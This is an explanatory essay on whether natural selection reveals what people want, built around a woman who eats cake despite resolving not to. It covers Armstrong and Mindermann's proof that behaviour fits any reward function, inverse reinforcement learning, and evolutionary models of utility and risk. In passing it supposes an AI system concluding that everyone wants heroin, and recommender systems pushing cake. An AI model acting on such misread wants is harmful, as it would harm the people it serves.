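# Inferring what people want from the fact that they evolved, and the circularity in doing so

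## Natural selection, motives and wants: the question and its terms

Humans evolved by natural selection, the process by which traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists, economists and philosophers have often treated this history as evidence about what people want. Selection shaped human motives, and motives are related to wants, so we should be able to infer something about wants from what selection did. Whether this reasoning works depends on a premise that is easy to miss and on what "want" means.

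A woman sincerely decides every morning to eat less sugar, and every evening she eats a slice of cake and enjoys it. Her habit is common. The 2025 twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that only 19% of adults and 9% of children in the UK met the recommendation for free sugar. Americans average 17 teaspoons of added sugar a day, according to the research protocol *Understanding the Determinants of Sweet Liking*, against an advised maximum of nine for men and six for women. Evolutionary biology explains fairly well why she craves the cake. Can we also infer from that explanation what she wants?

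### How selection produced a sweet tooth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes an example of Darwin's in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too. After enough generations, long legs are everywhere in the population. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals within a species differ, the differences are to some extent heritable, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Philosophers have since found populations that meet these conditions and fail to evolve, but the conditions are adequate as a sketch. None of these conditions involves what the wolf is trying to achieve, so a wolf can pass on its long legs without wanting descendants or anything else.

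Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of the genes it carries, to later generations. The word "expected" matters because the fittest wolf in a pack may die in a rockfall before it breeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares it to fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. Fitness also depends on more than the average number of offspring. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, another has one in odd years and three in even years, and their offspring do likewise. Both average two a year, but over two years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three. Fitness is therefore an abstract quantity, and not an obvious candidate for something a person could crave.

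Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, define adaptations as inherited, species-typical traits that develop reliably and that persisted because they solved problems of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives did at the time. The conditions of that time are the trait's ancestral environment. Their standard example is the taste for sweetness, which they write as a rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. The rule worked well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. Sweetness was also a sign of safety, because sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. The main exception in the review *The Human Sweet Tooth* is antifreeze, which is man-made and kills many dogs. Human newborns suck harder and make contented faces at a sweet taste, which is consistent with an unlearned liking. Sweetness is therefore a proxy, meaning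 something that was associated with fitness in ancestral conditions and that an organism has an inbuilt tendency to pursue.

The evolutionary explanation of the evening craving for sweet food is incomplete. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* separates the innate preference, which peaks in childhood and adolescence and then declines, from a learned one that may grow with exposure to sweet food. A bakery on the corner may therefore contribute to the craving. Another review, *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, argues that ancestral scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating and considers gut microbes as a further influence. If so, part of the craving is a product of selection on bacteria. The argument only requires that selection explain a good share of the craving.

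A mismatch occurs when a trait that selection favoured in ancestral conditions no longer has its old effect in present ones. Yong and colleagues sort mismatches by what has changed. In some, a cue becomes stronger or weaker, as when male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles exaggerate the colour, gloss and size of a female. Cake, which ancestral people did not have, is another example of a strengthened cue. In other mismatches, a new cue replaces the old one, as when moths steer by street lamps instead of the moon. In a third kind, the animal responds exactly as its ancestors did but now flies into a window.

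Calling the cake a mismatch is a claim about survival and reproduction, and does not imply that the woman is making a mistake. Biologists call a behaviour maladaptive when it is bad for fitness. Contraception is often maladaptive by that standard, but few of its users think they are making a mistake.

Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, and proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The ultimate explanation of the cake-eating is that a taste for sweet things helped the woman's ancestors get calories. The proximate explanation includes her taste receptors, her memory of last night's slice and perhaps a bad day at work. Both can be true at once. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*,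 recommends giving up the term "ultimate cause" because some biologists use it for the history of a trait and others for its adaptive function. Plainer wording avoids this ambiguity by distinguishing the reason selection retained the trait from what moves the individual now.

The reason a motive evolved need not resemble what a person wants. The online essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of sex, which people enjoy even when it cannot produce a child, and for which they invented condoms. Similarly, Spurrett (2018) notes in *The Descent of Preferences* that calorie-free sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. Someone who craves a sweet snack is motivated by its sweetness, rather than by calories or descendants.

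### Four readings of "preference"

Whether the cake eater wants the cake depends partly on what "want" means. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad observe that people working on AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act on the right values, often leave the meaning of "human preferences" at an intuitive level. They think some of the apparent agreement that AI should follow human preferences is merely verbal. The phrase is used in at least four senses, which give different answers about the cake eater.

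Economists have mostly used the leanest meaning of "preference", which is a disposition to choose. Someone prefers cake to no cake if she takes the cake when given both options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this definition is attractive because an observer can derive people's preferences directly from their choices. Economists call these revealed preferences. A woman who eats cake every evening seems to prefer it, but this is less obvious if on some mornings she throws the rest in the bin, since that choice suggests the opposite preference. A strict choice theorist can say that she has one disposition at eight in the morning and a different one at eight in the evening, but then has nothing to add about which is really hers.

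Spurrett uses "preference" for a psychological state that represents the expected value of an outcome or an action and helps a creature select what to do next. Such states need not be conscious or consistent with one another, and some insects plausibly have them. He distinguishes them from desires, which belong to the whole person and appear in the reasons people give for what they do. He also warns that his account suits rats and insects better than people. Whether the woman has a preference for cake in this sense is a question for psychology that can't be settled by watching her eat. Very likely some system in her brain puts a high value on cake at that hour, but she might instead be eating out of habit, without her brain having compared any options. Spurrett allows for creatures that have detailed preferences among foods but don't use preferences to switch between foraging and other activities.

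On a third reading, she prefers whatever satisfies her when she gets it. The protocol on sweet liking names the pleasure of the taste as a major reason why people eat too much added sugar, so the cake satisfies her for about ten minutes. Over a year, it is harder to tell, because the pleasure has to be weighed against a small disappointment every morning and possibly dental problems. This reading therefore has to specify a period of time, and whether she prefers the cake can depend on the period chosen.

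What she wants can also mean what she would endorse on reflection, given the facts and time to think them over. This reading appeals to philosophers because it allows for people being wrong about what they want. When she is calm, she says she wants less sugar, but on reflection she might decide that the cake is one of the better parts of her day, that her health is fine, and that the morning plan was mostly guilt from a leaflet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, she may not have a finished answer beforehand, and reflecting helps produce one.

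The evolutionary explanation bears most directly on the second reading, the motivating state in the brain, because it explains why human brains put a value on sweetness at all. Someone who concludes from this that deep down she wants the cake has switched to a different reading, what she would endorse. So has someone who concludes that she really wants to be healthy because the craving is only an evolutionary relic.

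### Who needs the inference

People still try this inference, with good reason, because nobody observes wants directly and anyone who has to guess at them needs somewhere to start.

An economist assessing a sugar tax has to decide whether evening cake purchases are evidence of what the buyers want or of weakness, and the case for the tax may depend on the answer. Some economists go further and use natural selection to predict what people will value. Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), predicts that with enough further evolution humanity's descendants will directly and abstractly value having more descendants. Biologists who study animal behaviour use selection more modestly, to interpret what animals do. Spurrett points out that most empirical work in behavioural ecology presumes some standard of efficiency for this, and a fieldworker watching a bird forage will usually base the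 standard on what would help the bird survive and reproduce. Philosophers who ask which values an AI system ought to follow need to know what they mean by "human preferences".

The problem is a practical one for designers of systems that learn what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that recommender systems commonly show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the items users find most rewarding. A grocery app built this way would soon put cake at the top of the cake eater's screen every evening. Many learning methods do allow for error, but they treat it as noise, assuming that people usually pick the better option and occasionally slip. Because the cake eater does the same thing every night, a system that expects random slips will infer that she is very fond of cake.

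*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes a person's policy, reward function and planner. Her policy is the full rule for what she does in each situation. Her reward function assigns a number to how much she wants each outcome or action. Her planner, which includes all her biases and limits, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer can learn at most the policy. If a woman eats cake every evening, her behaviour fits two explanations equally well: she wants cake and is good at getting it, or she wants less sugar but her planner fails in the evening. To choose between them, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which planners or rewards are reasonable. Observing the woman cannot establish that assumption.

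Evolution seems like an easy source of such assumptions. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider interferes, and then presses another. Has the outsider overridden what the agent wants, or changed it? One commenter replied that this is a question for biology. On this view, if the interference lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, it has damaged the agent, and there may be reason to say that the agent still wants the first button. If fitness stays the same, the agent's wants have changed. By this test, whether the cake eater is making a mistake would depend on how much eating the cake reduces the number of grandchildren she has.

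The worry about all such proposals is that they are circular. Inferring wants from evolution requires a bridge premise, a claim that links facts about evolution to claims about what someone wants, such as "Evolved creatures generally want what their inbuilt urges point at." The natural way to support such a premise is to observe what many evolved creatures want, which requires first deciding which of their behaviours show wants and which show mistakes. But that is the same kind of decision that people turned to evolution to make. It is often hard, and the essay *Ethics is not geometry* warns that anyone who searches all of human behaviour for values may meet many cases where they cannot say whether a rule of thumb is a bias or a preference. Denying the link between evolution and wants does not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann write that human goals are certainly not roughly the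 same as evolution's, and most readers will agree, but they will do so because of what they already believe about human wants.

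## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

However long an observer watches the cake eater, through restaurants, holidays and diets, her behaviour alone will not show whether she wants the cake or keeps failing to resist it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a paper they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, and the central proof is only two lines long.

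### Any wants fit any behaviour

The proof assumes that the observer knows all the situations the woman could be in, all the actions open to her and the odds of what follows from each. The observer also knows her policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Watching her further would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything she will do.

Suppose her day has only two situations. In the morning she can resolve to eat less sugar or not, and in the evening she can eat cake or leave it. There are four possible policies, and hers, π, is "resolve, then eat". A reward function R takes values from −1 to 1, and a planner p turns R into one of the four policies. p and R form a compatible pair if p(R) = π.

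One planner returns "resolve, then eat" whatever reward function it receives. Given a reward function that gives 1 for leaving the cake and −1 for eating it, this planner still produces her policy, so the pair is compatible. The same is true of every other reward function, and a planner of this kind can be defined for any policy. So for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Watching her therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could not produce her policy from any reward function.

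Nobody believes the woman would behave the same way whatever she wanted, as this planner implies, but that disbelief doesn't come from watching her. Her policy covers only what she does with the wants she has, while a planner also includes claims about what she would do if she had different ones.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover reward functions from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change what the person prefers. Some other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees the person act in enough different environments. Some ambiguity remains even if the observer assumes the agent is nearly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if an agent follows a known formula for choosing better actions more often, its behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential",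 which works like an amount added when the agent enters a situation and subtracted when it leaves. In all these cases the observer can still assume that the agent does roughly what is best by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that without this assumption, watching the agent in more environments need not help.

### Five accounts of the cake

Most people would say that the woman wants to be healthy and has a bias toward the present. A single reward function and a single bias explain both her resolution and her eating. Suppose the pleasure of a slice counts for 0.4 and the harm to her health counts for 0.6 against it, and that she halves the weight of anything that isn't immediate. In the morning both are still to come, so they count for 0.2 and 0.3, and she resolves not to eat. In the evening the pleasure is immediate and counts for the full 0.4, while the harm still counts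 for 0.3, so she eats.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. The first combines the "greedy" planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever her policy prescribes and 0 to everything else. On this account, she makes resolutions in the morning and eats cake in the evening because that is what she wants at each time, so she never makes a mistake.

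The second pair reverses both parts. Her reward function is −R_π, which penalises everything she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. For any planner p, the planner −p treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. In the third pair, the reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing, but the planner returns her policy whatever the reward, and she still eats cake.

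The same double negation applies to the sensible account. If (p, R) is the pair with the wish for health and the bias toward the present, then (−p, −R) is also compatible with her behaviour. Under this second pair, she wants to be ill, dislikes the taste of cake, and has a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants.

| Account | Planner | Reward | What a helper serving that reward would do |
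|---|---|---|---|
| Health, with a bias | Gives extra weight to the present | Health matters more than the slice | Keep cake out of the house |
| The same, negated | The planner above, inverted | Illness is good and the taste is bad | Supply cake, preferably stale |
| Perfect planner | Picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does | Leave her routine alone |
| Perverse planner | Picks the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does | Stop her doing what she does now |
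| Indifferent planner | Returns her policy regardless | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one it accepted. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's two authors, gives a more troubling example. People who try heroin then behave as though they want it. An AI system could conclude that everyone wants heroin, and that most people are making a mistake by never trying it.

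### How badly a helper can do

Armstrong and Mindermann also put a figure on the harm that a helper can do in ignorance. Let V(π, R) be the total reward that a policy π would earn on average by the standard of R, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. The regret of π is the difference:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the helper's policy rather than the woman's. Using a result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they state that every policy π satisfies:

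max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × [max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)]

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that anyone could incur. So whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least that large. Observation has not excluded any reward function, so the helper can't rule this one out.

The half comes from reversing the sign of the reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst totals that policies can earn, and call that gap M. The helper's policy falls short under R by the distance between its total and the best one. It falls short under −R, which reverses the ranking of policies, by the distance between its total and the worst one. The two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

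Suppose a grocery app decides each evening whether to send a customer cake. If she values cake at −1 and no cake at 1, and the app always sends cake, its regret each evening is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is 1 whether she wants the cake or not. No policy has a lower expected regret in the worst case.

The bound concerns only the worst case and gives no probability for it, so it is no reason to expect disaster from an app whose makers assume their customers are roughly sane. It also wasn't very new. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought that transferring the result from Everitt and colleagues had taken little work, and advised putting more emphasis on the draft's argument about simplicity.

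### Seeing the whole mechanism

Even looking inside the woman's head may not tell the observer what she wants. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates this with H, the button-pressing agent from the previous section. H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and an outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0), switches to the other button each time the outsider presses X, and shuts off after a fixed number of turns. This is H's complete program, so the observer already knows everything about how H works.

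The post offers three possible reward functions for H. R(0) counts presses of B(0), so X is something like forced brain surgery because it stops H from doing what it wants. R(1) counts presses of B(1), so X is more like a release from tiresome social obligations. R(2) counts presses of B(0) until someone presses X, then presses of B(1), and so on, so X changes which button H enjoys and H is rational throughout. A helper with access to X should not press it under R(0) and should press it once, immediately, under R(1). Under R(2), pressing X makes no difference to how well H does.

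One could reasonably respond that H has no wants, because nothing in its program resembles the value-representing states that Spurrett calls preferences. Human brains plausibly do contain such states, so a brain scan could be more informative than H's program. According to the post, we might learn more from the brain's wiring, but only with extra assumptions. Suppose a scan showed strong responses to cake in the evening and to thoughts of health in the morning. We would still have to decide whether the evening response is a want or an interference with one.

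Advertising raises the same problem. A shop shows its customers manipulative adverts, they buy the product, and the shop concludes that they like it. The adverts may have changed what the customers want, so that they are now acting rationally, or may have overridden wants that stayed the same. The purchases fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing the reward function, so it can't be used to find one.

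### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and a basic instruction such as "apply this planner to this reward function" takes 50 bits. That instruction turns any compatible pair into her policy, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits. Two or three basic instructions are enough to build any of the degenerate pairs from her policy, so those pairs are at most 1,000,150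 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

The perfect planner account puts all the details of her behaviour in the reward function, while the indifferent account puts them all in the planner. Demanding a simple reward function therefore favours the indifferent account, and demanding a simple planner favours the perfect or perverse one. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a woman who is perfectly rational at weekends and indifferent on weekdays. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either, because the indifferent account runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the penalty doesn't rule out the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

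The negated pair is even harder to rule out by simplicity, because (−p, −R) differs from (p, R) by only two minus signs. Even if simplicity led the observer to the sensible account, it would barely favour that account over one in which the woman wants the opposite.

If "reward" means whatever the planner tends to bring about, the negated pair can fairly be treated as the same account in different notation, because a planner that minimises costs does the same thing as one that maximises rewards. But that definition is itself an assumption about planners, though a very weak one that most people would accept without noticing. It also rules out the perverse planner. It does not show whether the planner is perfect or biased toward the present, which is the distinction that matters to an economist assessing a sugar tax.

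The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "00" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and the razor would then select the sensible pair. For any two languages, program lengths differ by at most a fixed constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude rigged languages by requiring the basic instructions to have a length that "we feel is intuitively low enough". They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

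I don't think this dependence on language rescues the razor, because anyone who rigs the language to give the sensible pair a short name must already know which pair is sensible.

 

It feels easy to judge that a friend wants to lose weight and has weak willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann compare such judgements to social skills, which come easily to people but are extremely hard to program. Human minds may be a little like a rigged language, in that they make these judgements seem simple.

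### What remains unproved

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs fit her behaviour and, given a reasonable language, are close to the shortest pairs that do. They leave open whether the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, in which case the razor would favour the wrong accounts, but they call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

One argument is that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases has to contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to specify the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, since they treat the person as either flawless or equally wrong at every step.

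Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them. When Slovic and Tversky studied a puzzle about gambles in 1974, their participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore seems to include information about whoever is judging, as well as the information in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

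All of this could be true and the conjecture could still be false, because the proofs do not rule out a sensible pair that is shorter than the degenerate ones. The sensible pair may be very long, but the policy is very long too. If the woman's brain produces her behaviour by planning from her wants with a bias toward the present, the shortest program for her policy may work the same way. That program would then contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would be slightly longer.

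A comparison with physics strengthens the objection. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. One could instead propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens afterwards. This pair of law and starting condition is also degenerate, and physicists haven't finished finding the right laws either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

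*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why choosing between theories that make the same predictions matters more for preferences than for physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts would make the same predictions as Einstein's. Two accounts of a person's wants can also make the same predictions, but an AI system that maximised one would act very differently from a system that maximised the other. This is a good reason to care about choosing correctly, but it isn't evidence that the sensible pair is longer. The post does assert that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is complete rationality, but that goes beyond what the paper proves.

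The objection therefore weakens the conjecture but does not affect the main theorem. It also assumes that the brain is neatly divided into wants and a planner. If the shortest program for her behaviour mixes habits, hunger signals and half-remembered advice, someone has to decide which parts count as wants, and they can't do that from the program's length.

### What assumptions can buy

An observer can avoid these results by making a normative assumption about the woman's planner or her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that ordinary people must be making such assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Evolution is an obvious possible source of these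 assumptions, though an inherited assumption could be universal and still be wrong.

Noisy rationality, the assumption that people's mistakes are random slips, fits several data sets well but fails for repeated mistakes like the cake eater's. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues improved on it with programs that inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, including short-sighted planning and a tendency to discount the near future steeply. The programs could do this because the researchers had specified which biases to look for.

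A wrong assumption about how someone makes decisions may not produce any visible failure, because the software still returns an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of decision-making is false, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can learn about someone who is still discovering what she likes. In its example, a film viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. She finds out how rewarding each choice is, while the observer sees only her choices. The results depend heavily on what the observer assumes about how she learns.

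Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average shortfall per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well at identifying her best option by guessing whatever she chose last time. If her total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the total shortfall from following the observer's guesses is at most 1 + f(T). When there are several situations, the observer guesses separately for each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

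However, the observer can't learn how much someone values the other options. A woman who always picks cake over fruit is choosing perfectly if she loves cake and gets nothing from fruit, but also if she likes them equally. No estimate can be close to both, so in the worst case the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

Alternatively, the observer can assume she is a "Boltzmann" learner, who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × her current estimate of its reward) and whose estimates converge on the truth. β measures how reliably she favours better options. Her occasional choices of fruit now help show how much she prefers cake. If she ends up eating cake on 80% of evenings and fruit on 20%, the observer can infer that cake is worth ln(0.8/0.2)/β, or about 1.39/β, more to her than fruit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if her estimates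 improve quickly enough, the observer's average error also goes to zero with high probability once she has tried every option.

| Assumption about her | Finding her best option | Matching her choice probabilities | Estimating the reward of every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Guaranteed | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed |

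The Boltzmann guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The observer needs a value for β, and halving it doubles the inferred gap between cake and fruit. The model also requires that β is never negative. With a negative β, the same evenings would imply that she prefers fruit and usually picks the wrong thing, as the perverse planner does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning and leave more realistic learners to future work.

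Both assumptions also imply that her mistakes from not yet knowing what she likes will fade with experience. That is plausible for someone choosing films, but much less plausible for a woman who has resolved every morning for twenty years to eat less sugar and has eaten cake every evening. An observer who assumes she is a no-regret learner will conclude that cake is her best option in the evening. If she really wants to be healthy and has a lifelong bias toward the present, she isn't a no-regret learner and the guarantee doesn't apply to her, but the observer couldn't tell this from her behaviour.

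## What selection theory predicts about motives

Watching the cake eater isn't enough to work out what she wants. We also need an assumption about her planner or her reward function, and the theory of natural selection is one place to look for it. Economists and biologists have used the theory to predict what evolved creatures will like, how they will treat risk and how long their satisfactions will last. These predictions help explain why she likes sweet things, but they are much less help in deciding how far that liking should count as a want.

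### Why creatures do not simply want descendants

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executors of adaptations. A person has tastes and urges that helped her ancestors reproduce, and she acts on them whether or not they help her reproduce. On this account, although selection favours fitness, evolved creatures need not want descendants or treat food, sleep and sex as means of getting them.

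Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why selection would favour creatures that care about things other than descendants. A creature that knew exactly how each action affected its number of descendants would do best if it cared only about descendants. Real creatures know far less. A mutation can fairly easily strengthen or weaken an urge for sex, but it is much harder for mutations to build a brain that knows from birth that a random human sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the odds vary with age and health.

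In their model, a creature has one chance to eat something or leave it. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. It sees a noisy sign of each probability and turns both signs into estimates by the same fixed rule. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, failing has a utility of 0, and the act of eating adds a utility of y. The creature therefore eats whenever y + δ > 0, where δ is its own estimate of how much eating improves its chances. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies:

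E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

Here Δ is the true difference, p − q. The equation means the creature should be undecided about eating exactly when eating makes no difference, on average, to its chances. If its estimates are already right at that point, the best y is zero, and a taste for food would not help it.

In one example, a creature chooses whether to eat by comparing its apparent chances of surviving to reproduce. It accurately sees its chance if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it goes without is always 1/3, but the sign it sees is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It takes both signs at face value. When the two options look equally good, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best taste for food, y, which is added to the apparent chance from eating, is 1/3. The creature survives to reproduce 50% of the time with no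 taste for food and about 52.5% of the time with the best one. If it knew both chances, it would survive to reproduce 55.6% of the time.

The taste for food makes up for some of the creature's errors, so its strength doesn't measure how valuable food is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needn't be enjoyable if an animal likes sex and knows what leads to it. Conversely, an urge can be overwhelming because the creature's information is so poor. People can't hold off blinking for more than a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have a good reason not to blink. The strength of the cake eater's craving therefore doesn't show that cake matters a great deal to her or to her genes.

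The same model gives a reason for temptation. Hunting conditions change quickly and a hunter can learn about them, so his doubts about a particular trip are worth heeding. His belief that he can safely skip a meal is less reliable, because he can learn little from several good years about whether famine will come next year. Selection would therefore favour a creature that can easily decide against a hunt but finds it hard to leave a steak in front of it. Making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at would have this effect. Such a creature would prefer having no steak around to eating one, and eating one to resisting it.

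This adds another explanation of the cake eater to those in the previous section. Perhaps she resolves each morning to avoid cake because an untouched slice makes her miserable, and eats it each evening because by then the slice is there. If so, her wants are consistent and she has no bias. A helper should still keep cake out of the house, but to spare her the temptation rather than to protect her health. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such conflicts are useful adaptations and need not come from a mismatch with modern life. Their model shows only that a dislike of unchosen options could have been useful. Their evidence that people have this dislike comes partly from familiar experiences, such as putting the cashews away before dinner.

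### Why creatures have preferences at all

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) gives a simpler reason why animals would evolve to like food rather than descendants. An animal that finds several unfamiliar foods has to learn which is best. If it judged each food by the number of offspring that followed, it would have very little data, because one animal has few offspring and luck affects how many. It eats far more often than it breeds, so it can learn much faster if it judges foods by how satisfying they are. An inherited liking for nutritious food effectively gives it the experience of many ancestors. Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which couldn't calculate to the end of the game and so scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board.

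Animals can learn well from such intermediate rewards. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two options whose odds of success they didn't know. The birds gave up some expected reward early on to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum reward. He also cites an experiment in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy participants began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed a stress response to those decks. People with damage to one part of the frontal lobes showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why they were bad. Feelings about intermediate outcomes seem to influence human choices, though the experiment can't show why selection favoured them.

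Values are also more compact than separate rules for each choice. With one hundred foods, a creature could in principle inherit a rule for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, or it could inherit a value for each food and pick the one with the higher value. Robson compares nature to an employer who can either dictate a worker's actions or set the worker's rewards, and who may do better with rewards when the work is unpredictable. This is only a metaphor, since nature has no intentions we could consult.

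Not every animal needs such values, because reflexes use fewer resources. Spurrett argues that preferences are worth having when an animal can do many different things and its surroundings vary in ways that matter to it. For example, a thirsty animal may see a watering hole with a predator nearby, and going there would take time and energy and put it in danger. If it can put an expected value on drinking now, waiting and looking elsewhere, it can choose among them efficiently. Efficiency alone would favour a complete and consistent set of such values, but Spurrett says that no organism has one, because signalling and processing also use resources. Even to turn cold into a reason to look for a coat, the human brain has to combine very uneven signals. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose, while the lips have almost no cold receptors.

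The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like these "vicarious selectors", because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. Heylighen (2026) develops the idea in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper mainly about whether AI systems have values of their own. His example is an animal that tastes a bitter berry and spits it out before the poison can kill it. More recently evolved selectors act further in advance. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn bush, whereas imagining the pain keeps her from stepping into it. Heylighen emphasises that these selectors never combine into a single utility function. They assess different things over different periods and can conflict. If he is right, the cake eater's liking for sugar and her concern about her health may both be selectors, and her biology need not mark one as the want and the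 other as the bias.

Heylighen also describes an organism's instinctive values as its internal representation of the demands of natural selection. He allows that taste can mislead an animal into eating a sweet but poisonous fruit, but says that selection weeds out animals that make such mistakes systematically. That is true only of mistakes that have existed long enough to affect who reproduces, and eating too much cheap cake is a recent one. His description also fits poorly with the result that Samuelson and Swinkels prove. In their model, values correct for an animal's misjudgements, so the value it places on an action may be far from proportional to the action's effect on fitness.

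Selection acts on behaviour and its consequences, and all these arguments go beyond that. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, acknowledge that selection could produce the same choices by giving creatures utility functions or by hard-wiring the choices. In the second case, the utility function is only an analyst's description of the creatures' behaviour. Similarly, in Armstrong and Mindermann's strangest pairs, a creature with reversed wants and a reversed planner would leave exactly as many offspring as one with neither reversed. The points about learning and economy make it likely that human brains contain something like values, but they don't identify which of those values are a person's wants.

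### A gamble with offspring

Economists have gone further and tried to derive how evolved creatures should feel about risk. Suppose, for example, that there are two types of creature, and offspring inherit their parent's type. Each member of the safe type leaves 1.4 offspring on average. Each member of the risky type leaves an average of 3 in good conditions and 0.5 in bad ones, and good and bad conditions are equally likely.

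If each risky creature's luck is independent, then in a large population about half do well and half do badly in each generation. The risky type grows by a factor of (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 per generation and outgrows the safe type. If all its members share the same luck, as in a drought, the whole type triples in a good generation and halves in a bad one. A good generation and a bad one together multiply it by 1.5, which is √1.5, or about 1.22, per generation, so the safe type outgrows it.

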